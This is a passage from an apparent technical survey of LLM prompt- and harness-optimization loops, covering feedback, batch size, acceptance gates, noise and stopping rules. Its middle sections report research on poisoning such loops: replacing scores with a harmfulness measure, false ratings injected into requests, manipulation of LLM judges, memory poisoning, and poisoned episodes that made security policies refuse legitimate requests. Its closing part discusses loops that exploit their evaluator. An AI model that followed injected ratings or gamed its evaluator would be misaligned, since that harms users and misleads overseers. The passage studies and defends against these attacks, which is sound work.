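A tight limit can also prevent a loop from reaching better versions. In the earlier example of school traffic, a loop with a ten-minute limit and a strict gate would stay at 8:00 and never reach the better departure time of 7:00, because every step the limit allows lowers the score.

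The same thing happens when several edits work only in combination. One new rule might have an agent save its intermediate results in a file, and another might have it read that file before answering. Neither rule helps alone. With a budget of one edit, SkillOpt's gate would reject whichever rule came first, because the score would only tie the current one and the gate requires an improvement. A budget of two edits would let the proposer add both at once.

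Some experiments are consistent with this objection. In GPO, writing a new prompt generally worked better than editing the current one, even under the same limit on changed words. Tang and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration. Their warm-up did harm, which also suggests that early limits can be too tight.

DUET's exemption for the first update proved useful for bad starting prompts as well as empty ones. Gao and colleagues deliberately started one solver with harmful instructions, such as to speculate where data were thin and to leave out references. The unlimited first update removed all of them, and the solver's score eventually rose from 91.1 to 95.8. If the same instructions had entered the prompt near the end of a run, when DUET allows only two edits per update, removing them could have taken several updates.

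Decaying schedules reduce the risk of a trap by allowing large steps early on, but they tighten whether or not the search has found a good region. Peng and colleagues therefore combined their limit with *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt. If accuracy changes by $\Delta E$, where $\Delta E$ is negative, the loop accepts the new prompt with probability

$$e^{\Delta E/T}.$$

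The temperature $T$ falls during the run. For a loss of five percentage points, the probability is 61% at $T = 0.1$ and 8% at $T = 0.02$. On the object-counting task, this gave better and steadier results, averaged over three seeds, than the limit alone.

Annealing could be slow to move the van's departure time out of its local optimum, because with ten-minute steps the loop would have to accept a worse departure and then keep moving earlier through a stretch where every score is the same. An occasional proposal without a step limit could try 7:00 directly, and the simulator would immediately show that it is better.

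## Feedback: what each update is told, and by whom

A step limit restricts the size of an edit, but the edit's direction depends on what the proposer learns from the last evaluation. Suppose the delivery van crosses the river for stops 5 and 6, then crosses back for stop 7 and arrives ten minutes late. The proposer can receive this result in four forms.

| Feedback | Example | What the proposer can infer |
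|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 0.70 | Whether this plan beats earlier ones |
| Error report | Stop 7: arrival 9:30, window closed 9:20 | Which stop is late, and by how much |
| Diagnosis | Stop 7 is late because the van crosses the river twice | Why it is late, and that grouping stops by river bank may help elsewhere |
| Suggested fix | Visit stop 7 before stop 5 | One particular edit to try |

A score with 21 possible values gives at most 4.4 bits of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Identifying the best of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible stop orders takes 61 bits, so without any knowledge of the map, even a perfect proposer could need at least 14 scores. A list of late stops gives up to 20 bits, which lowers the minimum to four lists.

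The simulator measures the score and the arrival times, but the diagnosis and the fix are interpretations. A fix can fail, since visiting stop 7 earlier might make stop 5 late instead. Textual gradients can combine a diagnosis with a fix. In the prompt optimizer *STEVE* (2026), they contain both an explanation of a failure and advice on improving the prompt.

### Direction and explanation

In *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) distinguish feedback that gives a direction from feedback that only names what is wrong. For example, "This coffee is too hot" is directional, while "The temperature is not quite right" only rules out the roast and the sweetness as the problem.

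GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten steps to minimize each of four functions of two variables, including a version of the curved valley that had trapped OPRO. Directional feedback gave the exact gradient, and non-directional feedback named the variable to change. Both models did better with directional feedback than with scores alone. When they had to work out a direction from their earlier scores, they did better than with no feedback but worse than with the gradient. This shows that a model can use a reliable direction, but written criticism of a prompt may not provide one.

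In *Improving Parallel Program Performance with LLM Optimizers via Agent-System Interfaces*, Wei, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested explanations and suggestions on real software. They optimized a mapper, a program that assigns computing tasks to processors and data to memory. One raw error message showed only that a "stride" did not match its expected value. The system added an explanation that the memory layout was unexpected, and a suggestion to adjust the layout or move tasks to another type of processor. It found both by searching the message for keywords, without using a model.

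On three benchmarks, feedback that combined raw output with explanations and suggestions consistently beat versions that left some of this out. Scores alone are especially uninformative here because most mappers don't run. Of 90 random mappers, 74 failed and scored zero, no matter how close they were to working.

After ten rounds, the GPT-4o loop's mappers were 3.8 times as fast as those that OpenTuner, a conventional tuner, found in 1,000 rounds with only running times as feedback. The two systems differ in optimizer as well as feedback, so the test on three benchmarks is better evidence about feedback. The suggestions are also only rules of thumb. One recommends moving more tasks to the GPU, although Wei and colleagues point out that small tasks may run better on a CPU.

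Any test of a feedback design needs a comparison with no feedback. Melcer and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve a prompt without showing it any results, and accuracy rose significantly on science and arithmetic questions. Feedback led to higher accuracy than no feedback on arithmetic and logic puzzles. On the puzzles, leaving the correct answers out of the feedback lowered accuracy, but replacing them with wrong answers had no significant effect.

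### Hidden choices in setting up a loop

Nie and colleagues cite a survey in which 9% of agent systems used automated optimization, even though popular software for building such loops already exists. They attribute the low figure to choices that an engineer has to make before the first round and that papers rarely discuss, rather than to missing tools or lack of awareness. They study three of these choices: the starting artifact, the length of each run that the proposer sees, and the number of runs it sees at once. They show experimentally that results vary with these choices, but they did not ask the builders of the other 91% why their systems don't use optimization.

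They compared starting from a single function with starting from a pipeline on two tasks from MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning problems. The pipeline had separate functions for preparing data, selecting features, training and prediction. Both versions came with the same written guidance, and each run had 20 updates. The feedback consisted of scores on held-out data and advice based on those scores. For a poor model, the advice was to improve its features, and for a very good one, it was a warning about overfitting.

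The single function's advantage on house prices is the stronger result because the function also did better on average, beating 64.1% of leaderboard entries against the pipeline's 43.8%. The second task was to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had disappeared. Scores on that leaderboard are so close together that the pipeline's best run finished 14 percentage points higher than the single function's, though it was only 0.43 points more accurate (80.43% against 80.00%).

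### How much of a run the proposer sees

The *credit horizon* is the number of steps of a run that the feedback covers. In the delivery loop, a ten-minute wait at stop 3 might make stop 15 late. Feedback on only the first five stops would include the wait but not the late arrival, so nothing in it would show the proposer that the plan needs to change. With feedback on all 20 stops, the proposer can find the cause, but it also has to read the details of every stop.

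Nie and colleagues tested this with programs that play eight Atari games, choosing each move based on the positions of objects on the screen. Before each update, the proposer received either a single move and its immediate reward or 25 to 400 steps of play. They ran each condition five times per game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored the programs on much longer stretches of play.

The longer horizon did better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, and the single step did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. The even split is surprising because the longer horizon provided much more evidence. In Pong, 20 updates covered 8,000 steps of play with the longer horizon and 20 with the single step. The team suggests that Space Invaders needs the longer horizon because a player has to coordinate shooting and movement, whose consequences come later, while immediate rewards may be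 enough in a game such as Freeway.

### How many examples go into one update

A loop that improves a reusable artifact also needs a *batch size*, the number of separate examples in each update. Suppose the artifact is a set of instructions for planning any day's deliveries. If each update uses only one day, the proposer might add the rule "avoid the bridge" after a road closure on Tuesday, then delete it after normal traffic on Wednesday. Small batches also make measured accuracy noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 50 percentage points with one example and 22 with five.

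A larger batch makes common problems easier to recognize, so early updates tend to help. Once the proposer has fixed those problems, the remaining failures may have little in common. Large batches drawn from a small training set also contain mostly the same examples, so each new batch gives the proposer little new evidence. This is probably one reason scores level off, though the experiments did not test it directly.

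Nie and colleagues compared batches of one, three and five examples on eight tasks from BigBench Extra Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning and language questions. Each run optimized a prompt and a function that extracts the answer from the model's reply, using 15 training examples, ten validation examples and 15 updates. Larger batches often improved validation accuracy faster at first and then levelled off, while with smaller batches accuracy fluctuated more but sometimes kept rising. The table gives accuracy on new questions for four of the tasks, with standard errors over three runs.

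| Task | Batch of 1 | Batch of 3 | Batch of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendation | 88.9 ± 3.8% | 68.3 ± 11.9% | 81.0 ± 1.6% |
| Ambiguous sentences | 53.7 ± 3.6% | 29.5 ± 9.1% | 52.6 ± 3.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 ± 3.9% | 38.9 ± 4.0% | 20.0 ± 9.9% |
| Causal understanding | 37.5 ± 14.6% | 40.8 ± 9.7% | 53.1 ± 1.8% |

A batch size of one was best on three of the eight tasks, a batch size of three on another three, and a batch size of five on the remaining two. Some of this ordering is probably noise. Every run had the same number of updates, so runs with batches of five used 75 examples (with repeats), compared with 15 for batches of one, but the extra examples brought no reliable gain.

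The best batch size also depends on the software framework. On causal understanding, a batch of five examples was best with two frameworks, but with a third, DSPy, accuracy fell from 47.2% with one example to 27.8% with five.

### All three choices together

The team then varied all three choices while improving a *harness*, the program around a language model that manages its prompts and actions. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The team tested 18 combinations, starting from one of two harnesses and showing Sonnet one, five or all 35 training tasks per update, with a tenth, half or all of each run.

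The best score on TBLite, the benchmark that supplied the training tasks, was 80.0%, from a single-file harness with a batch of five and a 50% horizon, meaning the proposer was shown half of each run. Showing it full runs instead lowered the score to 40.0%, and showing it 10% gave 46.7%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best score was 40.0%, from a four-module harness with a batch of five and full runs. The setup that scored best on TBLite scored 26.7% there.

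This experiment is weak evidence for Nie and colleagues' conclusion that performance is sensitive to all three choices. Each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a single task is worth 6.7 points. The 18 TBLite scores average 53%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If all 18 harnesses were equally good and all tasks equally hard, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the best of the 18 would score about 77% on average. Chance variation would be smaller if some tasks were harder than others, so the choices may still matter, but the experiment can't show which combination is best.

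### Splitting a context budget

Batch size and credit horizon compete for space in the prompt. With $B$ tasks and $L$ steps from each, the number of tokens is roughly

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}L).$$

Here $c_{\text{code}}$ is the length of the artifact, $c_{\text{task}}$ the fixed text for each task, such as its instructions, and $c_{\text{step}}$ the length of one logged step. About ten trial runs are enough to estimate them. From the TBLite results, Nie and colleagues derived the rule

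$$L^* \approx \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{step}}}.$$

Under this rule, 60% of each task's tokens go to its fixed text and 40% to the log. For example, if the fixed text takes 3,000 tokens and each step takes 200, the proposer should see ten steps per task, and each task takes up 5,000 tokens. If the budget is 60,000 tokens and the artifact takes 10,000, the remaining 50,000 have room for ten tasks.

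The rule gives about eight steps on TBLite and 51 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. To test it on DeepSWE, the team tried three combinations of batch size and horizon at each of five budgets. The combination closest to the rule was on average 0.3 percentage points below the best of the three. The shortfall would have been 2.9 points for always choosing the longest horizon, 3.1 for always choosing the largest batch, and about 2.1 for choosing at random.

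However, the rule picked the middle option at all five budgets, so avoiding extremes would explain the result equally well. With 53 test tasks, each task is worth 1.9 points. A rule derived from DeepSWE also did worse on TBLite. At a budget of 65,000 tokens, it chose eight steps and scored 44.1%, when 31 steps would have scored 62.6%. The formula is useful for calculating what fits in a prompt, but the factor of two-thirds needs more testing.

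### Which examples produce the score

Even with the right number of examples, a poor selection can make a loop unstable. If five of 20 test days are nearly identical Mondays, a plan-writing prompt that handles Mondays well gains five points out of 20 for solving one problem. Another random selection might contain no Mondays and favour a different prompt.

*Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IPOMP, a method for choosing the evaluation set. IPOMP groups the training examples by meaning and draws half of the set from across the groups. The other half consists of pairs that are as unlike each other as possible. During the run, IPOMP finds examples on which the candidate prompts produce almost the same pattern of results, with a correlation above 0.9, and replaces half of them with examples that differ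 strongly in meaning.

The tests used 20 evaluation examples, three prompt optimizers, two data sets and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with five runs per task. IPOMP raised average accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points over random selection. The standard deviation between runs fell to about 1.2 points, from a range of 3.5 to 4.8. Selecting examples with IPOMP added less than 1% to the running time in the main timing test. Accuracy improved as the evaluation set grew from 5 to 20 examples, then levelled off or fell slightly.

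The replacement step accounts for much of the stability with GPT-3.5. Without it, the standard deviation on the BIG-bench tasks rose from 1.2 to 3.4 points. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the step barely changed the standard deviation but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Replacing examples during a run also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. A prompt that got 16 of the old 20 questions right is not necessarily better than one that gets 15 of the new 20 right. A loop that accepts only improvements would have to rescore its current version after each replacement.

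### False feedback

These selection methods assume the scores are trustworthy. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of tampering with the requests or the feedback in an optimization loop. Over 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 used TextGrad to revise its own system prompt, the instructions that apply to every conversation. The requests were harmful ones from a standard safety test, and a separate model scored the replies for helpfulness.

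The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the system fulfils. The table shows how many percentage points this rate rose from its starting value of 7% or 8% to its highest value during the run.

| Condition | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, honest helpfulness scores | −2 |
| Harmful requests, honest correctness scores | +18 |
| Scores replaced by a measure of harmfulness | +48 |
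| False ratings inside the requests | +23 |
| False ratings inside the requests, with boundaries marked | +7 |

Harmful requests alone did not compromise the system when the optimizer received helpfulness scores. After the first batch, the optimizer added safety instructions to the prompt, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. This protection depended on the metric, and attack success rates rose when Zhao and colleagues scored correctness instead. They think the helpfulness score also rewards harmlessness to some extent, which would explain the increase.

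Replacing the scores did the most damage, raising the attack success rate to 54%. A second optimizer gave nearly the same result. The other attack needed no access to the scorer, because the attacker put text imitating a rating into the requests. It still had a 10-point effect when only a tenth of the requests came from the attacker.

The defence, called *highlighting*, marks where each request begins and ends, so that the proposer can identify a false rating as part of the request. It cut the effect from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. The highest success rate was still 15%, compared with 5% in the run without false ratings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is partial.

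The false scores probably did more harm than wrong answers did to prompt optimization because the scores consistently rewarded one kind of behaviour, which the optimizer could learn. On two of the three data sets that Melcer and colleagues used, the wrong answers were random, so no instruction could have produced them reliably.

### Protecting the feedback channel

A harmful edit to a system prompt affects every later conversation, whereas a harmful request normally affects one reply. An acceptance rule gives no protection if it uses the same corrupted score, and elitist retention would preserve the harmful edit. The corruption is also hard to see, because a bare number looks the same whether it measures helpfulness or harm.

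In the delivery loop, customers' comments might go into the same prompt as the simulator's results. A comment that imitates a simulator result could then influence the next plan. Marking the comments as untrusted text reduces this risk. The acceptance rule should also take each plan's score directly from the simulator, so that a misleading comment can lead to a bad plan but can't change that plan's score.

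That separation is harder to maintain when the evaluator is itself a language model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews attacks on such evaluators, including ones in which the text under evaluation manipulates the verdict. The score is then false even though it arrives through the proper channel. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent metrics and flagging large disagreements, though they did not test this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise argues for keeping evidence of quality separate from the score a loop optimizes.

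Later work on related attacks suggests that warnings are not enough. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an instruction to distrust stored memories and a method that cross-checks them using several lines of reasoning. Both limited the use of false memories but did not reliably prevent it. *SecOPD* (2026) instead trains a model to follow the trusted task and ignore instructions inside untrusted data. With the strongest attack tested, attackers succeeded about a tenth as often against SecOPD as against the best earlier defence. Because this approach changes the model's weights, someone who can only call a model through a provider can't apply it. The result also concerns injected instructions, not false scores in an optimization loop.

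A loop that learns its own defences also needs accurate feedback. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a system that writes security rules after analyzing harmful episodes. One poisoned episode was enough to make it refuse legitimate requests, and each of ten poisoned runs had at least one such refusal. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the system misclassifies a harmless episode as harmful.

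Reporting both kinds of error to the proposer should help keep it from making rules too strict. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a loop that tunes a defensive prompt shows the proposer both the attacks that got through and the legitimate requests that the defence blocked. If the proposer saw only the attacks, it would have no evidence that a stricter rule was blocking legitimate requests.

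## Rules for accepting, rejecting and undoing a change

A loop may need both a step limit, which bounds the size of a change, and an acceptance rule, which bounds the harm that the evaluator can measure. The earlier slip in the departure time from 8:15 to 9:15 would pass a step limit, but an acceptance rule would probably catch it because the simulator's score would fall. A step limit would also block a complete reordering of the stops, even though that might be the best plan so far.

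The simplest acceptance rules, such as SkillOpt's gate, compare two total scores. A total can rise even when some results get worse. For example, an increase from 14 to 15 on-time stops may consist of four stops gained and three lost. A rule meant to protect what already works has to count gains and losses separately.

### STEVE: gains on hard cases against losses on easy ones

*STEVE* applies this idea to prompts to address a failure its developers saw in ordinary textual-gradient loops. In one example, a prompt started at 74.1% accuracy. An edit based on a question the model had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while an edit based on a question it had got right lowered accuracy to 38.5%. But when the loop kept editing in response to failures without checking the results, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 73.2% after 12 steps, slightly below where it started.

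By then the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens long. A similar prompt for yes/no questions had gained a rule on what counts as a "project", with categories such as TV shows and spinoffs. The rule presumably helped with one hard question, but the model had to process it for every other question too.

STEVE therefore draws criticism only from failures and checks each edit against earlier successes. Before the first step, it puts the training examples that the starting prompt handles correctly into a *preservation pool*. Each step then begins with four examples that the current prompt gets wrong. One model writes a criticism of what went wrong in them, and another writes three candidate prompts. The loop tests each candidate on the four hard cases and on 20 examples drawn afresh from the pool, and computes

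$$\text{net} = G - \lambda_t \max(0, L), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t.$$

$G$ is the gain in accuracy on the hard cases, $L$ is the loss on the preservation examples, and $\lambda_t$ is the penalty at step $t$. The candidate with the highest net score replaces the current prompt if that score is above zero. Suppose a candidate gains 0.30 and loses 0.10. At step 5 the penalty is 2, so the net score is 0.10 and the candidate passes. At step 15 the penalty is 3, so the net score is 0 and the same candidate fails.

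The main runs had only 12 steps, so the penalty rose from 1.5 to 2.6. Fixing one of the four hard cases is a gain of 0.25, which outweighs the loss of three of the 20 preservation examples at the first step but only one at the last.

Even this can be too lenient. Suppose the current prompt handles 80% of all tasks, and a change fixes a quarter of the remaining 20% but breaks 15% of the tasks the prompt already handles. The fixes add 5 points and the losses subtract 12, yet the first-step gate would accept the change. At an accuracy of $a$, gains outweigh losses only if $G/L$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, which is 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. A penalty of 1.5 is right for a prompt with 60% accuracy.

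The pool also stays fixed, so it does not protect tasks that the loop learns to solve during the run. STEVE has a second safeguard against both problems. After the last step, it selects the prompt from the whole run that performs best on separate validation examples.

### STEVE's results and ablations

The main experiment tested ten reasoning benchmarks with each of three models as the critic and editor, for 30 settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered the questions. STEVE was best or tied for best in 27 settings. On average, it scored more than 15 points above the starting prompt and about 3.4 above REVOLVE, the strongest competing optimizer. The worst results matter more for reliability. TextGrad ended below the starting prompt in five settings and REVOLVE in one, while STEVE always ended at least 3 points above the starting prompt.

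A smaller test used GPT-5.4 mini to answer and GPT-5.4 to optimize. On hard versions of object counting and geometric shapes, STEVE scored 52% and 44%, while TextGrad scored 44% and 34%. STEVE beat TextGrad by half a point or less on data-science code and on grade-school maths, where the starting prompt already scored 98.0%.

The ablations used GPT-4o as critic and editor.

| Version | Grade-school maths | Yes/no questions | Object counting |
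|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Criticism from successes only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Criticism from all examples | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Criticism from failures, no gate | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Full STEVE | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

The gate adds 1.7 to 3.5 points. The "all examples" row has the same scores as TextGrad in the main experiment, so that version probably had no gate either. If so, restricting criticism to failures adds another 1.4 to 5.1 points. The version without a gate did not collapse as in the 12-step example, perhaps because the final prompt, chosen on validation examples, came from before the decline.

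Each of these tests had only 100 questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain, although they are all in the same direction. Accuracy on object counting was 92.0% with 5 preservation examples, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. A larger sample measures losses more accurately and should not make the gate worse, so part of this pattern is probably noise. The default penalty schedule beat every alternative on this benchmark, which may mean that the team chose it using this benchmark.

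The checks add about 72 model calls per step. A full run on object counting made around 2,300 calls and cost about $4.

### How noise defeats a gate

Suppose a loop has a prompt that solves 70% of all possible tasks, and the proposer writes eight new versions that are exactly as good. The loop scores each on 100 independently drawn tasks. One such score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 4.6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

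The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 76.5%, which is 6.5 points better than it really is. If the loop scores the current prompt the same way and accepts anything higher, it will replace that prompt about 87% of the time, for no benefit.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers candidates of unequal quality. If their true accuracies have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $e$, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by an average of

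$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, 1.42 for eight. With $s = 3$ points and $e = 4.6$, the winner appears to be 7.8 points better than the average candidate. Only 2.3 of those points are real.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the loop stores the winner's 76.5% and compares new versions with it, a version with a true accuracy of 73% has only about a one in five chance of scoring higher on 100 new tasks. The loop then seems to have converged, although it is keeping a prompt whose true accuracy is only 70%. Elitist retention makes this worse because it keeps the highest measured score, which is partly due to luck.

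Most loops also use the same small set of tasks in every round. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out tasks when the loop reused 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points above when it reused 256.

GEPA, a prompt optimizer that returns the version with the best validation score, showed the same problem. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the improvement measured on 16 validation examples was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

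This affects a prompt for planning any day's deliveries, because the loop can test the prompt on only a sample of days. A delivery plan scored by a simulator with fixed travel times is unaffected, because a second run gives exactly the same score.

### Better comparisons

The most direct remedy is to retest the apparent winner on new tasks. On another 100 tasks that had no part in its selection, its expected score is 70% again. The current version should be tested on the same new tasks, because this makes the comparison less noisy. When two equally accurate versions give different results on only 10% of tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 points if they share tasks and 6.5 points if they don't.

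A loop can also accept a candidate only if it leads by a set margin. In the example with eight candidates, requiring a 16-point lead would keep the chance of a useless replacement below 5%. But it would also reject almost every candidate that is really 5 points better, so a margin this wide is practical only with more tasks or shared tasks.

Repeating a measurement helps when the same version can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging four runs halves the error from this variation. It doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, which requires testing on different tasks.

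*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the fixed margin with a test that can stop at any time. The test counts only tasks that only one of the two versions solves. A score starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins such a task, and shrinks by half each time it loses one. The loop accepts the new version if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better than the old one, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

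In one set of runs, there was little room for improvement and the model's answers were random enough to make the scores noisy. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve results on separate questions. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

The 5% applies to each decision, so 100 useless proposals could lead to five acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead spreads one error budget over the whole run and gives each later change a smaller share. If the shares halved each time (2.5%, 1.25% and so on), they would never add up to more than 5%. With PACE's stakes, however, the tenth change would then need at least 25 wins. The paper does not prove that its full system is safe when the proposer can learn to exploit the test.

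Stricter rules do not always lead to better artifacts. Hu and Tang compared several stricter rules with accepting the best candidate whenever it scored higher. With 16 tasks, a conventional significance test lowered the final gain on a question-sorting benchmark by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another. Choosing a candidate on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average than the simple rule, a difference within the noise. On that benchmark, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt usually helped a lot, but a strict test could reject it. Stricter rules look better in ZayxShawn's experiments, where there was at most one real improvement to find.

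Whatever the rule, a final test on unused tasks gives a more accurate estimate of the gain. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 tasks, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The test took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had used on candidates. Choosing among versions by their final test scores would bring back the winner's curse, so the test has to stay out of the loop.

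### Fixed checks, retries and rollback

A larger sample cannot correct an evaluator that favours the wrong things, such as a language model whose ratings diverge from people's. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) argues that a language model judge should only advise and should not be able to overrule fixed checks. Wahi bases this on months of running prompt-optimization loops for contract review, compliance and code assessment.

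In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the text of that change. None of them can run tests or edit the prompt. A separate coordinating agent does both. For a prompt $S$ and a proposed change $p$, the rule is

$$\text{apply } p \text{ if } M(p)=T(p)=1, \qquad \text{keep } p \text{ if } R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

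$M$ is 1 if the change passes the fixed checks, $T$ is 1 if the Teacher approves, and $R$ is the pass rate, measured here for the prompt with and without the change. The fixed checks normally allow at most two edits to instructions and one new example. They also reject text that tells the model to read files or run commands, and any change that alters the required output format. Since a change only has to keep $R$ level, changes with no measured benefit can accumulate. SkillOpt's stricter gate prevents this.

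Running the fixed checks first also saves money, because they cost almost nothing. On a suite of 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and grading took about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite took about 45 million.

If a change is rejected, the proposer gets the reason and may revise the change up to three times for each kind of rejection. If a change is accepted but lowers the pass rate, the loop diagnoses the newly failing cases and asks for a repair. After three failed repairs, it *rolls back* to the last version known to work. Rolling back a prompt is easy because the loop only has to save the old text, but restoring an earlier delivery plan does not bring back a van that has already left.

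Over roughly 50 rounds on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The suite with that starting rate has nine cases, so passes probably fell from eight to three. The count slightly overstates how much the automatic checks caught, because it includes a prompt whose scoring rules had been deleted, which Wahi says only a human audit caught.

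Two of the rejections occurred because the proposer's instructions allowed three new examples per change, while the fixed check allowed only one. The instructions should state the same limits that the check enforces.

Retries also give a bad change more chances to pass. If the Teacher wrongly approves a certain kind of bad change 20% of the time, three independent attempts raise the chance of approval to about 49%. In PROCTOR, the proposer retains the Teacher's earlier objections, so the attempts are not independent. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better for the task, or it may only be better suited to the Teacher.

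Wahi raises this as a risk but doesn't measure how often it happens. Limiting retries reduces the risk, and testing the prompt after each change catches cases where the pass rate falls. Testing would miss a change that the Teacher approves but that leaves the pass rate the same.

### When to stop

PROCTOR stops after three consecutive rounds without a better pass rate. This rule is easy to apply but can end a run too soon. Even if each round has a 20% chance of improving the pass rate, three consecutive rounds will bring no improvement about half the time.

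In a loop that overwrites its current answer, continuing can also do damage. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (a different team from the one that had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts), derive a stopping rule from two probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. If the current answer is correct with probability $b$, one more repair changes that probability by

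$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta,$$

which is positive only while $b < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This boundary is also the level at which accuracy settles if the loop repairs forever, as with the 20% in the earlier two-state example.

On grade-school maths problems, an ordinary repair loop had $\alpha = 0.423$ and $\beta = 0.020$, which puts the boundary at 0.954. In a stress test, the values were 0.320 and 0.786, for a boundary of 0.289. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a repair would raise that chance by 11 percentage points in the ordinary loop but lower it by 45 in the stress test.

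To make the stress test harsh, the team changed numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of the problem, for example from "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", and left the verifier's copy unchanged. The test's damage rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary repairs cause damage.

The loop estimates $b$ by having a verifier model vote eight times on whether the answer is correct, then combining the votes with the verifier's known error rates. In the stress test, the verifier accepted 36% of wrong answers and rejected 18% of correct ones, and 70% of first answers were correct. Given these rates, an answer with four votes in favour has a 27% chance of being correct, just below the boundary, so the loop repairs it. With five votes the chance is 75%, so the loop stops.

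The full method, VRR-Stop, estimates the error rates from repeated votes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from up to 300 labelled repairs. In the stress test, it got 72.2% of answers correct with an average of 0.72 repairs, while always making five repairs left only 11.6% correct. But never repairing gave 70.0%, a difference within the noise, and stopping at a simple majority of votes gave 69.0%. In the ordinary loop, five repairs did best, with 87.5% against 84.5% for VRR-Stop. The method's main benefit was avoiding a large loss of accuracy without anyone having to know in advance whether repeated repairs would help or harm.

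VRR-Stop needs a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A Llama 3 8B verifier accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes carried almost no information. VRR-Stop misestimated the verifier's error rates and kept repairing answers, and 22.3% of the final answers were correct, compared with 80.3% without repair.

For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. This brought the result back to 79.3%. The margin is so wide that an answer with four or more votes can never be replaced. In the ordinary loop, the fallback reached only 81.0%.

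The boundary can also move during a run, because the loop fixes the easy errors first. In the ordinary loop, the chance of a successful repair fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, while the risk of damage stayed low. If that risk stayed at 2%, the boundary fell from about 95% to 62%, so a loop using the first-round figures would keep trying to repair many answers it should leave alone.

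## Rising scores and decay in what is not scored

A gate protects only what the evaluator measures, so a loop can raise its score while the artifact gets no better, or even worse. Write $R(x)$ for the quality that people want in version $x$ and $\hat R(x)$ for its measured score, the proxy. A round makes false progress if

$$\hat R(x_{t+1}) > \hat R(x_t) \quad \text{while} \quad R(x_{t+1}) \le R(x_t).$$

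As Wahi notes, a proxy that scores every version too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. False progress requires errors that favour some versions over others, and a loop that can reach the favoured versions. Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so experiments estimate it with a measure that the loop did not optimize, such as human ratings.

Apart from lucky scores, which disappear on retesting, false progress has three main causes.

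| Cause | Example in the delivery loop | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the evaluator | The travel-time table gives one bridge as 0 minutes, so plans start to cross it often | Correct the table and rescore the plan |
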